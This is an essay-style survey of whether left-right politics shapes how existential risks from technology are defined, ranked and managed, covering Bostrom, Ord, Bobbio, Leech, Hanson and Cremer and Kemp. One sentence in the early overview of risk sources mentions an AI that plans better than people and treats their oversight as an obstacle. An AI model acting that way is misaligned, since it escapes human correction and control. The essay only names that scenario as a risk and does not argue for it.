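# Whether the left-right divide matters for managing existential risks from technology

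## The question and its terms

An existential risk is a danger that could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects. The usual technological examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, uncontrolled artificial intelligence and extreme climate change. People bring their political commitments to these dangers, but writers on the subject disagree about whether those commitments matter here. Some hold that they do not, because extinction would end both socialism and conservatism. Others answer that people's political values still determine what counts as a catastrophe, which danger should get money first and what a government may do about it.

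Both positions are hard to test as stated because "existential", "left", "right" and "matter" each have more than one meaning, and people on both sides switch between them.

### What makes a risk existential

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines it more briefly as a risk that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The definitions differ in whom they cover. If thinking machines outlived the last human, Earth-originating intelligent life would still exist, so the case would fall outside the first half of Bostrom's definition. Ord's definition refers to humanity, but he explains, in a passage discussed in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*,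 that he does not mean to exclude the environment, other animals or successors to *Homo sapiens*.

Both definitions cover extinction as well as survival in a ruined state. Ord divides the ruined state into unrecoverable collapse, in which people have lost civilization and cannot rebuild it, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but in "a terrible form, with little or no value".

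This distinction is the important one for politics. Whether the human species has died out is a question of fact, and a Marxist and a monarchist would give the same answer. But Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe has to be *premature* extinction. Judging whether extinction is premature requires some idea of how long the species could have survived, but it doesn't require a view about how people should have lived.

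Calling a future a dystopia requires a view of what makes a future good. If a world government permanently abolished private property and had the technology to prevent its return, a libertarian would call this the loss of everything worth having. Some socialists would call it harsh, and others would call it justice at last. The reactions would roughly reverse if a permanent caste of owners had machines that did all the work while everyone else lived on the owners' charity. These observers disagree about what humanity's potential is for, and none of them has made a factual mistake. Anyone who uses the wide definition of existential risk therefore makes a value judgement before estimating any probability, and critics of the field dispute whose values those are.

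One way around the difficulty is to focus on extinction. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, keeps as far as possible to what could kill everyone and how likely that is. This leaves out collapse and dystopia, which many people who use the term also worry about. The review also distinguishes existential risk from global catastrophic risk, a looser term that includes disasters humanity could survive. Researchers have no single definition of global catastrophic risk. One threshold in use is 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another is the death of a tenth of the world's population, which is about eighty times as many deaths.

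There is no standard list of existential risks, according to *Global existential risks* (2023), a briefing from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre. Lists usually include asteroids and supervolcanoes alongside human-made dangers. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review covers four main sources of human-made risk. A large nuclear war could put enough smoke into the upper atmosphere to dim the sun for years. One team of modellers expects that such a war between the United States and Russia would kill over five billion people, though another team expects less soot and milder effects. Biotechnology could allow a state, or eventually a small group, to build a pathogen more dangerous than any in nature. Advanced AI could make wars worse or speed up the development of other dangerous technologies, but the scenario most directly tied to extinction is losing control of a system that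 plans better than people do and treats their oversight as an obstacle. Extreme climate change seems very unlikely to kill everyone directly, although some researchers argue that scientists have neglected the worst cases. It could also make every other threat worse.

ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks direct extinction unlikely in the nuclear case as well. Nuclear war and climate change therefore rank lower if only extinction counts, but they may rank higher if unrecoverable collapse counts too. The choice of definition thus affects which risks get priority, and so which get funding. Policy Horizons Canada treats the whole debate as a question of how governments should divide limited attention and funds among threats that differ in likelihood and timing. Some of the critics it summarizes want the effort to go to present problems such as climate change and inequality. Probabilities alone cannot settle that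 dispute, and inequality is a familiar subject of left-right disagreement.

### Left and right

The political use of "left" and "right" began in the French National Assembly of 1789, where supporters of the old royal order gathered to the right of the president's chair and supporters of the revolution to his left. What the terms stand for has changed a good deal since. In *Left and Right*, the Italian political philosopher Norberto Bobbio (1996) insists that they are relative terms, which name positions in a space that itself moves. The nineteenth-century left was liberal, then democratic, then socialist. Allan Cameron, who translated the book, gives a British example in his introduction. The Chartists' demand for a vote for every man was radical in the first half of the nineteenth century. Fifty years after the movement's demise, with the campaign for women's votes under way, it was much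 less so, and today it would look reactionary.

Bobbio still thinks that the left and right have kept fairly constant attitudes to equality. Human beings are alike in some respects and unlike in others. He argues that people on the left give more weight to the likeness when they think about what makes a good community, and tend to believe that the inequalities which most offend them are social and removable. People on the right give more weight to the differences and are readier to accept nature, custom and tradition. The left demands equality for everyone in everything only in utopias. A real proposal has to specify who shares, what they share and by what criterion. For example, giving the vote to all adults is more egalitarian than giving it to all men, which is more egalitarian than giving it only to men who can read. Any plan for a disaster raises the same questions, such as who gets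 the vaccine first and whether need, rank or money determines the order.

The historian Perry Anderson, in *A Sense of the Left*, objects that Bobbio conflates several logically independent questions: whether human inequality is a fact, whether people can alter it, whether it serves a function, and in which direction it is changing over history. The objection seems right, since a person can think inequality is natural and still want to correct it, or think it can be altered but is too useful to reduce. A survey that measures ideology with one question about redistribution will classify such people poorly.

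Equality also leaves out a large part of politics. Bobbio treats liberty versus authority as a separate axis, so left and right each have a democratic and an authoritarian form. Similarly, political scientists often distinguish an economic dimension (taxes, ownership and the regulation of business) from a social one (religion, family, policing and the nation). Many voters want both higher taxes on the rich and stricter abortion laws. Policies against existential risk fall on both dimensions. A rule that makes AI companies pay for the damage their systems cause is mainly economic, while the surveillance of people who might build a weapon is a matter of liberty and authority. Some writers would drop left and right and classify people by their attitude to technology.

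Bobbio also considers whether new problems fall outside the left-right divide, much as many people now say existential risk does. His examples are the Greens and bioethics. When he wrote, in the mid-1990s, Green concerns had spread through every party, but he expected the divide to reappear inside the ecological movement and thought it partly had already. On bioethics he found strict and permissive people in both camps, though on abortion the parties had mostly taken the sides one would expect. If an issue starts out without a political label, that is weak evidence that it will stay that way.

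### Party, ideology and country

Much of the available evidence concerns parties, because pollsters can record a respondent's party with one question and legislatures record votes by party. Party membership is a common but imperfect stand-in for ideology, because parties also seek office. Cameron reports Bobbio's example of the Italian Socialist Party, which allied with the right in national government and with the left in local government, wherever that brought it posts.

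Electoral rules add to the mismatch. First-past-the-post voting tends to produce two main parties, while proportional representation allows more. The Republican Party in the United States therefore includes religious traditionalists, libertarians and business owners who might support three different parties elsewhere. Supporters also learn their side's positions from its leaders, through signals that political scientists call party cues.

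The usual measure in this field is the partisan gap. If 60 per cent of one party's supporters call a danger serious and 50 per cent of the other's do, the gap is 10 percentage points. A reader cannot tell from this figure whether the two groups differ in their values or have merely listened to different leaders.

The terms' meanings also vary by country. In the United States a "liberal" is left of centre, while in much of Europe the word suggests support for free markets. In China, people who defend the Communist Party and its political system count as the left, and people who favour liberal democracy count as the right. A result about Democrats and Republicans therefore can't be assumed to hold in another country until somebody repeats the study there.

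### Five claims inside one question

"The left-right divide is relevant to existential risk" could mean any of the following.

1. **Ranking.** Ideology shapes how experts define the risks and put them in order. To test this, one would compare experts' definitions and estimates with their political values, and check whether people with the same evidence but different politics reach different lists.
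2. **Fear.** Ideology predicts which dangers ordinary citizens worry about. Surveys can answer this directly, provided that they ask about several dangers. Someone who worries more about everything is no guide to the effect of politics on any one risk.
3. **Remedies.** Ideology decides which responses people will accept. The best evidence comes from studies that hold the danger constant and vary the policy.
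4. **Capture.** Ideology can take hold of an issue that began outside it. A single survey is useless here. One needs a series over time, or the history of an earlier issue that went through the change.
5. **Coalitions.** Ideology limits who can work together. The evidence lies in votes, treaties, joint campaigns and the alliances that broke down.

A person can consistently accept some of these claims and reject others. Citizens of both parties might fear a danger equally but fight bitterly over the law against it. An issue with no partisan gap this year may have a wide one in five years, so a survey that finds both parties equally afraid does not refute the claim about capture. Disagreement over remedies does not rule out a coalition either, because politicians can vote for the same bill for opposite reasons. In much of the argument about existential risk and politics, one side offers evidence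 about fear and the other offers evidence about remedies.

Engineered pathogens illustrate the difference. Experts disagree widely about how likely such pathogens are to destroy humanity. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie rated the chance of outright extinction from an engineered agent "extremely low". Ord put his estimate for the coming century as high as 1 in 30. Definitions may explain part of the gap, since Ord's notion of existential risk includes unrecoverable collapse, and the lack of past cases to count surely contributes too. The disagreement has no obvious connection to equality, the market or tradition.

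In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules would mirror those in all existing life. They argued that natural predators would probably not eat such bacteria, and that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would probably not stop them. Other biologists can check each step of that argument without knowing how its proponents vote, so the provisional answer is that the left-right divide does not matter for ranking this danger either.

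Suppose that two citizens, one on the left and one on the right, fully accept the biologists' argument. Someone still has to enforce the halt. The state may need power to inspect private laboratories. The government could legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers, or trust them to police themselves. A treaty may have to admit foreign inspectors if the ban is to hold abroad. A conservative who distrusts regulators and a socialist who distrusts companies can disagree on each of these points even if they agree on how great the danger is.

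## The argument that survival comes before left and right

A socialist and a conservative both need living people if they are to get anything they want. Most of the case for setting left and right aside comes down to this observation. It is at its best when applied to extinction alone, because then nobody has to judge which futures are worth having. The steps are:

1. Human extinction would end every political programme, along with everyone who might have gained from it.
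2. The physical danger does not depend on anyone's ideology.
3. Every side therefore has a reason to reduce the danger.

The claim that physical danger doesn't depend on politics holds for what a weapon does once somebody uses it, but much less well for the chance that somebody will. An engineered virus would infect people in the same way whoever was in office. *Let's depoliticise both COVID-19 and the climate*, from Victoria University of Wellington, argues that political compromise works well for deciding who gets a factory's jobs or owns a fishery, but less well against natural threats. A compromise between two parties' positions on a virus does not change the virus. But politics does affect whether anyone builds the virus or launches the missiles in the first place, and ideological conflict can itself make a war more likely.

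The conclusion is also modest. A party can have a reason to reduce a danger and a stronger reason to spend its time and money on something else, so whether it should act on the danger depends largely on how strong the first reason is.

### A common cause for many values

*Existential risk as common cause*, a post Gavin Leech wrote under the name technicalities (2018), tries to show that the argument for putting survival first is very strong. Leech starts with someone who thinks that only art makes life worth living. Extinction would permanently end all aesthetic experience, so even this person should want to prevent extinction. Leech then replaces "art" with a blank, which the reader can fill with almost anything. He borrows a long list of candidates from Caspar Oesterheld, which includes values favoured by the left, such as equality, communism and collective property, and by the right, such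 as authority, tradition and property.

Leech admits that "the end of the world is bad" is an obvious claim. He argues for a stronger one, that people with all these values should make reducing existential risk their priority. This follows only if extinction is fairly likely fairly soon and people can do something about it. They must also be consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and give reasonable weight to future lives. If so, he thinks it implausible that one lifetime spent directly promoting equality or tradition could outweigh all the equality or tradition the future might hold.

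He also lists the people who can ignore the argument:

- those who are well over 99 per cent confident that nothing can affect the chance of extinction;
- nihilists, and avowed egoists (though he notes that the philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks even egoists have to care);
- "parochialists", who put duties to people close to them above duties to any number of distant others;
- people who think life is bad on balance, or that humanity does more harm than good;
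- people who worry more about a future of immense and lasting suffering than about an empty one;
- people who reject expected value as a guide to moral decisions, or who think that once there is enough of a good thing, more of it has no moral significance;
- people whose ethics tells them to honour a value instead of promoting it.

The last exemption may be the largest. It depends on the distinction between honouring a value and promoting it, which Leech takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A person honours honesty by being honest, and promotes it by bringing about more honesty in the world. Kantians, Aristotelians and some religious believers mainly honour values, so the argument does not apply to them unless preventing extinction is itself a duty or a virtue, or fits easily under one.

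Leech does not discuss left and right, and most of his exemptions, such as the one for nihilists, have little to do with them. Parochialism is more political, since putting family, congregation or nation first is a common theme on the right. Some deep ecologists, who tend to be on the left, might welcome a world without people. Leech replies that they would have to hope for a disaster that killed every human but spared the rest of nature, and that they should still work against anything that threatened all life.

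Religion divides people in a different way. *Existential risk from a Thomist Christian perspective* argues for reducing the risk within the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, and calculates that survival could mean 100 million billion future people with very good lives. Dominic Roser, another Christian, suggested in the comments under Leech's post that believers have somewhat less cause for concern than atheists, because God may also act. Their disagreement is about providence and does not depend on views about taxes or the state.

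Another commenter raised the more awkward objection that the blank can also be filled with evils. Extinction would end suffering, cruelty and injustice, and perhaps more people agree that these are bad than agree that any particular thing is good. Leech answered that few people hold avoiding an evil as their primary value. The commenter replied that the real issue is how much weight the goods and the evils carry. That seems right, and it means the argument depends on an optimistic judgement that the future will contain more good than bad. Ord himself did not always make that judgement. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books, who finds Ord's case for the long-term future incomplete, notes that when Ord was younger he sometimes took comfort in the thought that humanity's destruction might not be bad at all.

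Leech put his own confidence at 70 per cent and warned that convergence of this kind "is often suspicious" when people are persuading themselves or others. His post makes it plausible that left-wing and right-wing values both give some reason to prevent extinction, but it doesn't establish that this reason outweighs everything else people on the left and right care about.

### Keeping the cause out of party politics

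The argument also has a practical side. In *The Precipice*, Ord recalls that fear of nuclear war once roused concern "from the elite to the grass roots", and takes this as evidence that existential risk could do so again. He advises readers not to be tribal about protecting the future and not to present it as the cause of one political side. *The Precipice Book Review*, a reader's account of the book, mentions other things he tells worried people to avoid, such as acting unilaterally and going on about the subject. The reviewer suspects that Ord leaves his picture of a flourishing future vague on purpose, so as not to polarize his audience, but finds that this also makes it hard to imagine what one is fighting to save.

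The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The case for being nonpartisan* gives a reason for such caution. Once people associate an idea with a rival tribe, they stop weighing it and start defending their own side. According to the essay, this has already happened to animal welfare and climate change. The essay is about reducing suffering, but its reasoning also applies to existential risks.

Ord's advice to keep the cause out of partisan hands is evidence against the idea that left and right are inherently irrelevant to it. The advice would be unnecessary if the cause could not become partisan. It makes more sense as a strategy than as a description of how people already see the matter.

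### What a party would pay for safety

A simple calculation illustrates how strongly the shared interest in survival would motivate a party that also wants to win. Suppose the party values its own victory at 100, its rival's at 40 and extinction at 0, and has an even chance of winning if humanity survives. Survival is then worth 70 to the party, the average of 100 and 40. With a 10 per cent risk of extinction, the expected value is 0.9 × 70 = 63. Reducing the risk to 5 per cent raises this to 0.95 × 70 = 66.5.

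The party should therefore accept a fall of up to about 6 percentage points in its chance of winning in return for halving the risk. If *p* is its chance of winning, survival is worth 40 + 60*p*, and the party breaks even where 0.95 × (40 + 60*p*) = 63, or *p* = 0.439.

The answer changes a great deal with the party's opinion of its rival:

| Value of the rival's victory | Value of survival | Gain from cutting the risk from 10% to 5% | Chance of winning the party would give up |
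|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 | 4.5 | 23.7 points |
| 40 | 70 | 3.5 | 6.1 points |
| 0 | 50 | 2.5 | 2.6 points |
| −50 | 25 | 1.25 | 0.9 points |
| −100 | 0 | 0 | none |

In the bottom row, survival is on average no better for the party than extinction, so the cut in risk is worth nothing to it. If its chance of winning then fell below one half, it would prefer a *higher* risk of extinction. Few real politicians would say they were in that position. But the party that rates its rival at −50 still wants the cut and would give up less than one point for it, so partisan hostility can stop cooperation long before anyone prefers extinction.

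There are at least four ways in which real politics could differ from the case that favours cooperation.

### When the rival's victory looks like the catastrophe

Some people do think of the other side's victory as a disaster. For most of the period between 1950 and 2000, according to The Liberal Patriot, an American political newsletter, only about 50 to 60 per cent of Americans cared which candidate became president. By 2020 more than 80 per cent said that they cared "a lot" or "a great deal". These answers show that people see more at stake in elections than they once did, which widens the gap in the calculation between the value of winning and the value of losing. But someone can care a great deal about an election and still think that defeat would be far less bad than extinction.

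Defenders of the common cause can reply that victories are rarely permanent. A party that loses an election can win the next one, but nobody recovers from extinction. Suppose a party values an ordinary win by its rival at 40 and a permanent tyranny at −100, and thinks the rival's win has a 10 per cent chance of turning into the tyranny. The rival's victory is then worth 26 on average, and the party would still give up about 4.5 percentage points of its own chance of winning for the cut.

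This reply works only if the tyranny is not too terrible. If the tyranny is valued at −1,000, a chance of about 13 per cent that the rival's victory becomes permanent cancels the whole value of the cut. People who see their opponents as would-be tyrants with new technical means of staying in power might well give figures like these. Leech exempts anyone who thinks some futures are worse than extinction, and he concedes that their position lacks what impressed him about the original argument, its independence from particular values.

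One could instead count permanent tyranny as an existential risk, as Bostrom's and Ord's definitions allow. Both parties could then say they wanted to reduce existential risk, but each might mean keeping the other out of office. The wider definition brings back the disagreement about what makes a future good. That disagreement is also why Cremer and Kemp (2024) object in *Democratising Risk* that the field's dominant definition rests on values most people do not share.

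### When the sides disagree about the odds

The calculation assumed that everyone accepts the same figures. Its 10 per cent risk happens to match Ord's estimate for advanced AI over the next century, as reported in *The Precipice Book Review*. A party that put the risk at 0.1 per cent, and thought the policy would cut it to 0.05 per cent, would give up only about 0.06 of a percentage point of its chance of winning, even if it objected only mildly to its rival. A party that thought the policy useless would give up nothing.

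Evidence often cannot resolve such disagreements. *Group biases in long-term policy design* points out that researchers can seldom test a long-term policy without implementing it, and that even then people will probably keep arguing about the result unless it is extreme. Meanwhile, experts' conclusions may drift towards whatever is socially popular. The paper suggests collecting information about experts' biases, including political ones, and checking how far their recommendations follow those biases.

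Estimates can also differ widely among people with the same general outlook. One commenter on Leech's post cited a model in which reducing existential risk costs $100,000 per life saved, compared with $3,500 for a charity that protects people from malaria. Another cited an estimate of $3 to $1,000 per life saved for work on AI risk, counting only people alive now. The two figures for existential risk differ by a factor of at least 100, with no sign that party affiliation explains the gap.

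In reply, Leech warns against treating high uncertainty as if it were low probability, and thinks that someone who knows very little about the future should give more attention to the worst cases. He also cites Ord's argument that a low risk is no excuse for ignoring the problem, because it implies a long future. At a 10 per cent risk of extinction per century, humanity can expect to last roughly ten more centuries, and removing the risk for one century saves a tenth of that, or about one century. At a 1 per cent risk, humanity can expect roughly a hundred centuries, and removing the risk for one century saves a hundredth of that, again about one century. On these assumptions, people who think the risk is low should value removing it for a century about as much as people who think it is high.

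The assumptions are demanding, however. The sceptic must care about people thousands of years from now almost as much as about people today, and must believe that reducing the risk is possible. Leech takes seriously a doubt he attributes to Jeff Kaufman, about whether anyone can make progress without good feedback on what is working. Ord's arithmetic doesn't resolve this doubt, because a policy with no effect on the risk saves nothing, however long the future is. The arithmetic is also of little use to a party that cares about the next ten years.

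### When one side pays

Extinction would kill everybody, but the cost of preventing it may fall mostly on one industry, region or class. An article on Oxford University Press's blog (2020) questions whether climate change is a non-political issue, partly because it affects people differently and because acting on it may have serious economic consequences for some. The article argues that a crisis would be non-political only if it threatened everyone in similar ways. Extinction comes closer to meeting that condition than almost any other danger, but the remedies usually affect some people more than others.

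In the original example, the rival's victory is worth 40. If the safety measure leaves the party's supporters 5 points worse off whichever side wins, survival is worth 65 to them. Even with the lower risk, their prospects are worth 0.95 × 65 = 61.75, less than the 63 they have without the measure, so they should oppose it. They would break even at a loss of about 3.7 points. A rival with matching preferences loses nothing and gains the full 3.5, so it should be enthusiastic. The party's supporters might seem not to care about survival, though they value it exactly as much as the rival does.

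The two sides can bargain, however. The party that bears the burden loses 1.25 points by accepting the measure, and its rival gains 3.5. If a point is worth the same to both, the rival can compensate it fully and still be 2.25 points ahead. Compromise can therefore settle who pays for a vaccine factory, even though it cannot change how deadly the pathogen is. But the losses often come before the compensation. People in a mining town who have heard promises of new jobs before have good reason to doubt them, and the party that made the promise may lose office before keeping it.

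### When the means are open: pulling the rope sideways

Two parties could agree about the odds, share the costs and still want different policies. *The Precipice Book Review* reads Ord as endorsing some form of world government, and calls this probably his most controversial recommendation. A nationalist who fears extinction as much as Ord does could reject it outright.

The economist Robin Hanson offers a way around the problem in *Policy Tug-O-War*, a post quoted by the economics site Econlib (2007). He imagines every possible policy as a point in a space with thousands or millions of dimensions. Public debate concentrates on a few of them, such as the level of tax or regulation. He cites the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that one dimension explains 85 per cent of the variation in votes in the US Congress, and that a second explains most of the rest. Hanson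 thinks this reflects how people form coalitions, and that many of the neglected dimensions have a large effect on human welfare.

Hanson compares the main political disputes to ropes in a tug-of-war. Most people pick a side and pull, partly to reassure their friends that they are loyal. So many people are pulling that one more hardly moves the rope, and that person has little reason to be confident about which way it should go. Someone who wants better policy should pull the rope sideways. Few people will bother to resist, and since few have thought about that direction, the person has a better chance of finding an improvement. On taxes, for instance, Hanson would hold the overall rate and the share paid by the rich constant and ask what else the government could tax, such as leisure or even height.

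Hanson does not mention existential risk in the post, but the method is easy to apply to it. A government could keep its research budget the same size and move some of the money from general biology to detecting new pathogens early in sewage. This does not change the tax rate or the size of the state, so neither party gives up anything it usually fights for. In a later post, *To Oppose Polarization, Tug Sideways*, Hanson recommends the approach to political commentators. He argues that if they merely switch sides now and then to show their independence, readers may see this as an attempt to rearrange the existing coalitions, and the conversation may stay just as political.

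Hanson acknowledges that a sideways proposal has more trouble getting support and attention. He also expects readers to try to translate it into a position for or against more taxes, and to suspect its author of disloyalty if they fail. A commenter on the post doubted the evidence, arguing that sorting votes along a line doesn't show why politicians vote as they do. This matters because Hanson's argument depends on the line coming from coalition-building. If it came from deep differences in values, more of the supposedly neutral directions might matter to one side.

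Opponents can also adjust to a sideways pull. In a discussion of a physical test of the metaphor, *Pulling the rope sideways*, one commenter reported that the technique works well for shifting a stuck car, where nothing is "actively adjusting to thwart you". Biologists who lost grants to the sewage programme might object, but they would probably not win the backing of a whole political party. A ban on a profitable line of research would give companies, their workers and their representatives a strong reason to resist, and they would look for allies in existing political camps. Sideways policies are therefore most promising when they are cheap and obscure, but some existential risks may need expensive and prominent remedies.

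## Political values in how experts define and rank existential risks

Before political parties can bargain over existential risks, someone has to list them. The people who do this professionally work in existential risk studies, a small academic field with its main centres in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. If their political values affect what they list, ideology matters before any politician sees a proposal.

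*Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, makes the most detailed argument that values shape the list of existential risks. Both worked in the field when they published the first version in 2021, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp criticize a combination of three beliefs that they call the techno-utopian approach. Transhumanists think it would be valuable for people to become, or give way to, "posthuman" beings who live longer and are cleverer and happier. Total utilitarians rank outcomes by the sum of well-being across everyone who ever lives, so they prefer a larger population of happy people to a smaller one. Strong longtermists think that, in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever has the best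 expected effects on the very distant future. Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an ideal type and accept that few writers hold every part of it, but they find much of it in the books that made the field known, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*.

Together these beliefs produce an unusual idea of catastrophe. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes by their relation to "technological maturity", roughly the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. Humanity can die out before reaching it, stall on the way, reach it in an irredeemably flawed form, or reach it and later come to ruin. Cremer and Kemp imagine people living sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's scheme, that stalled future is an existential catastrophe, as is a nuclear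 war that kills everyone next year.

Bostrom puts these two outcomes in the same class, but he doesn't necessarily think they are equally bad. Someone who measures the loss by the number of happy future lives, however, will find them nearly equal, because both would prevent almost all the lives that spacefaring posthumans could have had.

### How values get into a ranking

The effect of values is clearest in the choice of whether to count future people. Estimates of how many people could still live run from 10¹⁶, if humanity stays on Earth, to 10⁵⁸ happy simulated minds, if its descendants settle much of the universe. In one case Bostrom uses, there is a 1 per cent chance that 10⁵⁴ people will live. Cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point then saves 10⁵⁴ × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² lives in expectation, far more than rescuing a billion people today. If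 only the roughly eight billion people now alive count, the same cut saves 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻²⁰ lives, less than a billionth of a life. Two analysts who agree on every probability could therefore value the cut differently by a factor of about 10⁴².

Ord's definition does not specify what humanity's "potential" is, and he proposes that people first make themselves safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" to work it out. Cremer and Kemp object that this is circular, because people must know what the potential is before they can tell which dangers threaten it. For instance, unrecoverable collapse means a permanent return to life without agriculture, and people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality would need a further argument to call that an existential catastrophe. The objection is much weaker for extinction, which Cremer and Kemp expect most people to want to avoid.

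Researchers also choose which scenarios to study. Cremer and Kemp think the field looks too hard for a single hazard that could kill everyone. This favours dangers such as hostile AI, where one can tell a complete story and few data exist to rule it out. Climate scientists have far more data, which limits what they can plausibly claim. Cremer and Kemp prefer the approach of disaster researchers, who study the hazard together with people's exposure, their vulnerability and the effects of their response. A moderate volcanic eruption could do enormous damage if it hit badly protected infrastructure. Spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet may look fairly safe, but temperatures would rise rapidly if a war stopped it for long enough. Starting from vulnerability rather than hazards will tend to shift an analyst's attention from weapons and laboratories towards poverty and public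 services.

Experts must also judge how to weigh very small, uncertain probabilities. Philosophers illustrate the problem with "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger who claims to be a wizard promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for a wallet. The chance that he is telling the truth is tiny, but the reward is so large that its expected value exceeds the wallet's. Cremer and Kemp see the same danger in multiplying tiny changes in risk by astronomical populations, and suggest ignoring scenarios below some threshold of plausibility. Defenders of such calculations usually reply that the chance of an AI catastrophe is far from tiny. That is a good reply if Ord's estimate of 10 per cent is even roughly right, but it doesn't apply to more speculative dangers.

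Funding can change a field's priorities without corrupting anyone, because young researchers go where the jobs are. Cremer and Kemp report that by December 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on AI risks (not all of them existential), $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics, and $37 million for global catastrophic risks in general. Its founders are the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million, and the technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn co-founded CSER. It's hard to see a partisan pattern in these gifts. Moskovitz has been a major donor to the Democrats, and Musk spent heavily on Donald Trump's 2024 campaign, yet both paid for work on AI safety.

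### How unrepresentative the approach is

Cremer and Kemp call the techno-utopian approach a fringe view. In a survey they cite, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism, so the share who are total utilitarians must be smaller. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association drew 760 responses. Of the respondents, 90 per cent were men, and the median age was in the early thirties.

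Calling these views "fringe" is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is too weak to establish it. The second survey covered only people who had joined a transhumanist club, so it doesn't show how many outsiders agree with them. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how the wider public would answer. They also cite studies in which ordinary people sometimes share the experts' intuitions about extinction, depending on how researchers frame the question.

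Longtermism is contested even within effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and supplies much of the field's money and staff. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) reports that, of about 250 people surveyed who were actively involved in the movement, about 45 per cent disagreed that longtermist causes should be its primary focus and about 25 per cent agreed. A researcher who works on a larger survey of the movement replied that the most engaged members put AI risk and biosecurity first. Both could be true if those members are more longtermist than the rest.

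Cremer and Kemp grant that an unpopular view may be correct. They object to a small and unusual group deciding which risks everyone should run. They would separate the scientific questions, about what could cause a global catastrophe or extinction and how likely it is, from the ethical ones, about how bad extinction would be and which kinds of society are good. They also ask researchers to:

- state their moral and factual assumptions openly;
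- adopt methods from climate science and disaster research;
- recruit people with a wider range of backgrounds and beliefs;
- submit policy recommendations to citizens' assemblies and then to a broader public.

They defend the last two reforms partly on grounds of accuracy, citing models by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a varied group of problem-solvers outperforms a more uniform group whose members are individually more accurate. They also expect democracy to prevent extreme decisions, because they think ordinary citizens would be unlikely to agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic utopia.

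John Halstead, a researcher who has written on climate risk, raised a problem for this kind of programme in the discussion under the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (2023), a call for a more varied field written principally by Gideon Futerman. He argued that if most voters were climate sceptics and wanted to repeal every climate policy, a radical democrat who also wanted people to respect peer-reviewed science would have to give up one of those commitments. Cremer and Kemp's separation of science from ethics partly resolves this, because scientists can estimate the warming and citizens can decide how much of it to risk, but it helps little when citizens reject the estimate.

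### Criticism from the left

Cremer and Kemp mostly want to reform a research method. Other critics think existential risk studies protects capitalism. In *Extinctiopolitics*, Davidson (2022) borrows Freud's idea of a screen memory, a memory that stands in for something more disturbing. He argues that the image of the whole species dying reminds people of present disasters, above all the climate crisis, while hiding the social conditions behind them. On this reading, the field both acknowledges and represses capitalism's tendency to destroy the natural world.

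Confirming this would take evidence that people become less interested in the economic causes of climate change after hearing about extinction. Davidson also says that Bostrom and Ord put the chance of human extinction in the next century at one in six, but the figure is Ord's and covers every existential catastrophe, not only extinction. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists keep making the same mistake.

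In *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of their book *Calamity Theory* (2021), Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods note that Bostrom's 2002 classification excludes genocide by definition, because genocide destroys a people and not the species. Bostrom described even the worst disasters of the past as "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. They find this callous, and also inconsistent, because people who commit genocide try to eliminate some ways of being human for good, which could itself count as permanently curtailing humanity's potential. Schuster and Woods also quote the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who says that Indigenous peoples have already lived through the collapse of ecosystems, forced relocation and cultural disintegration that others now fear from climate change.

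A researcher can study extinction separately from genocide without thinking genocide unimportant, just as an oncologist can ignore heart disease, so excluding genocide proves little by itself. The exclusion becomes a problem when the same researcher uses the threshold to decide where the world's money should go, and Bostrom does argue that reducing existential risk should come before other good causes. The point about potential is also sound, because if human potential includes a variety of peoples and cultures, destroying one of them permanently reduces that potential. Whether the reduction is drastic enough to be existential is another value judgement.

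Schuster and Woods also dispute Bostrom's claim that scholars have neglected the subject. Bostrom had found about 900 papers on dung beetles in a research database and fewer than 50 on human extinction. When Schuster and Woods repeated the search in March 2020, they found 2,103 on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction, but 7,166 on genocide. Their count shows that Bostrom's search terms were narrow, but not that many people had studied what could kill everyone, because genocide scholars mostly study other questions.

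Their most openly left-wing complaint is that the field offers no substantial critique of capitalism, although an economy that needs endless growth may eventually exhaust what it depends on. This complaint fits Bostrom's early work better than the whole field today. CSER's (2024) announcement of a statement of principles by its researchers and their collaborators mentions "deepening social inequality" among the challenges that catastrophes make harder to face.

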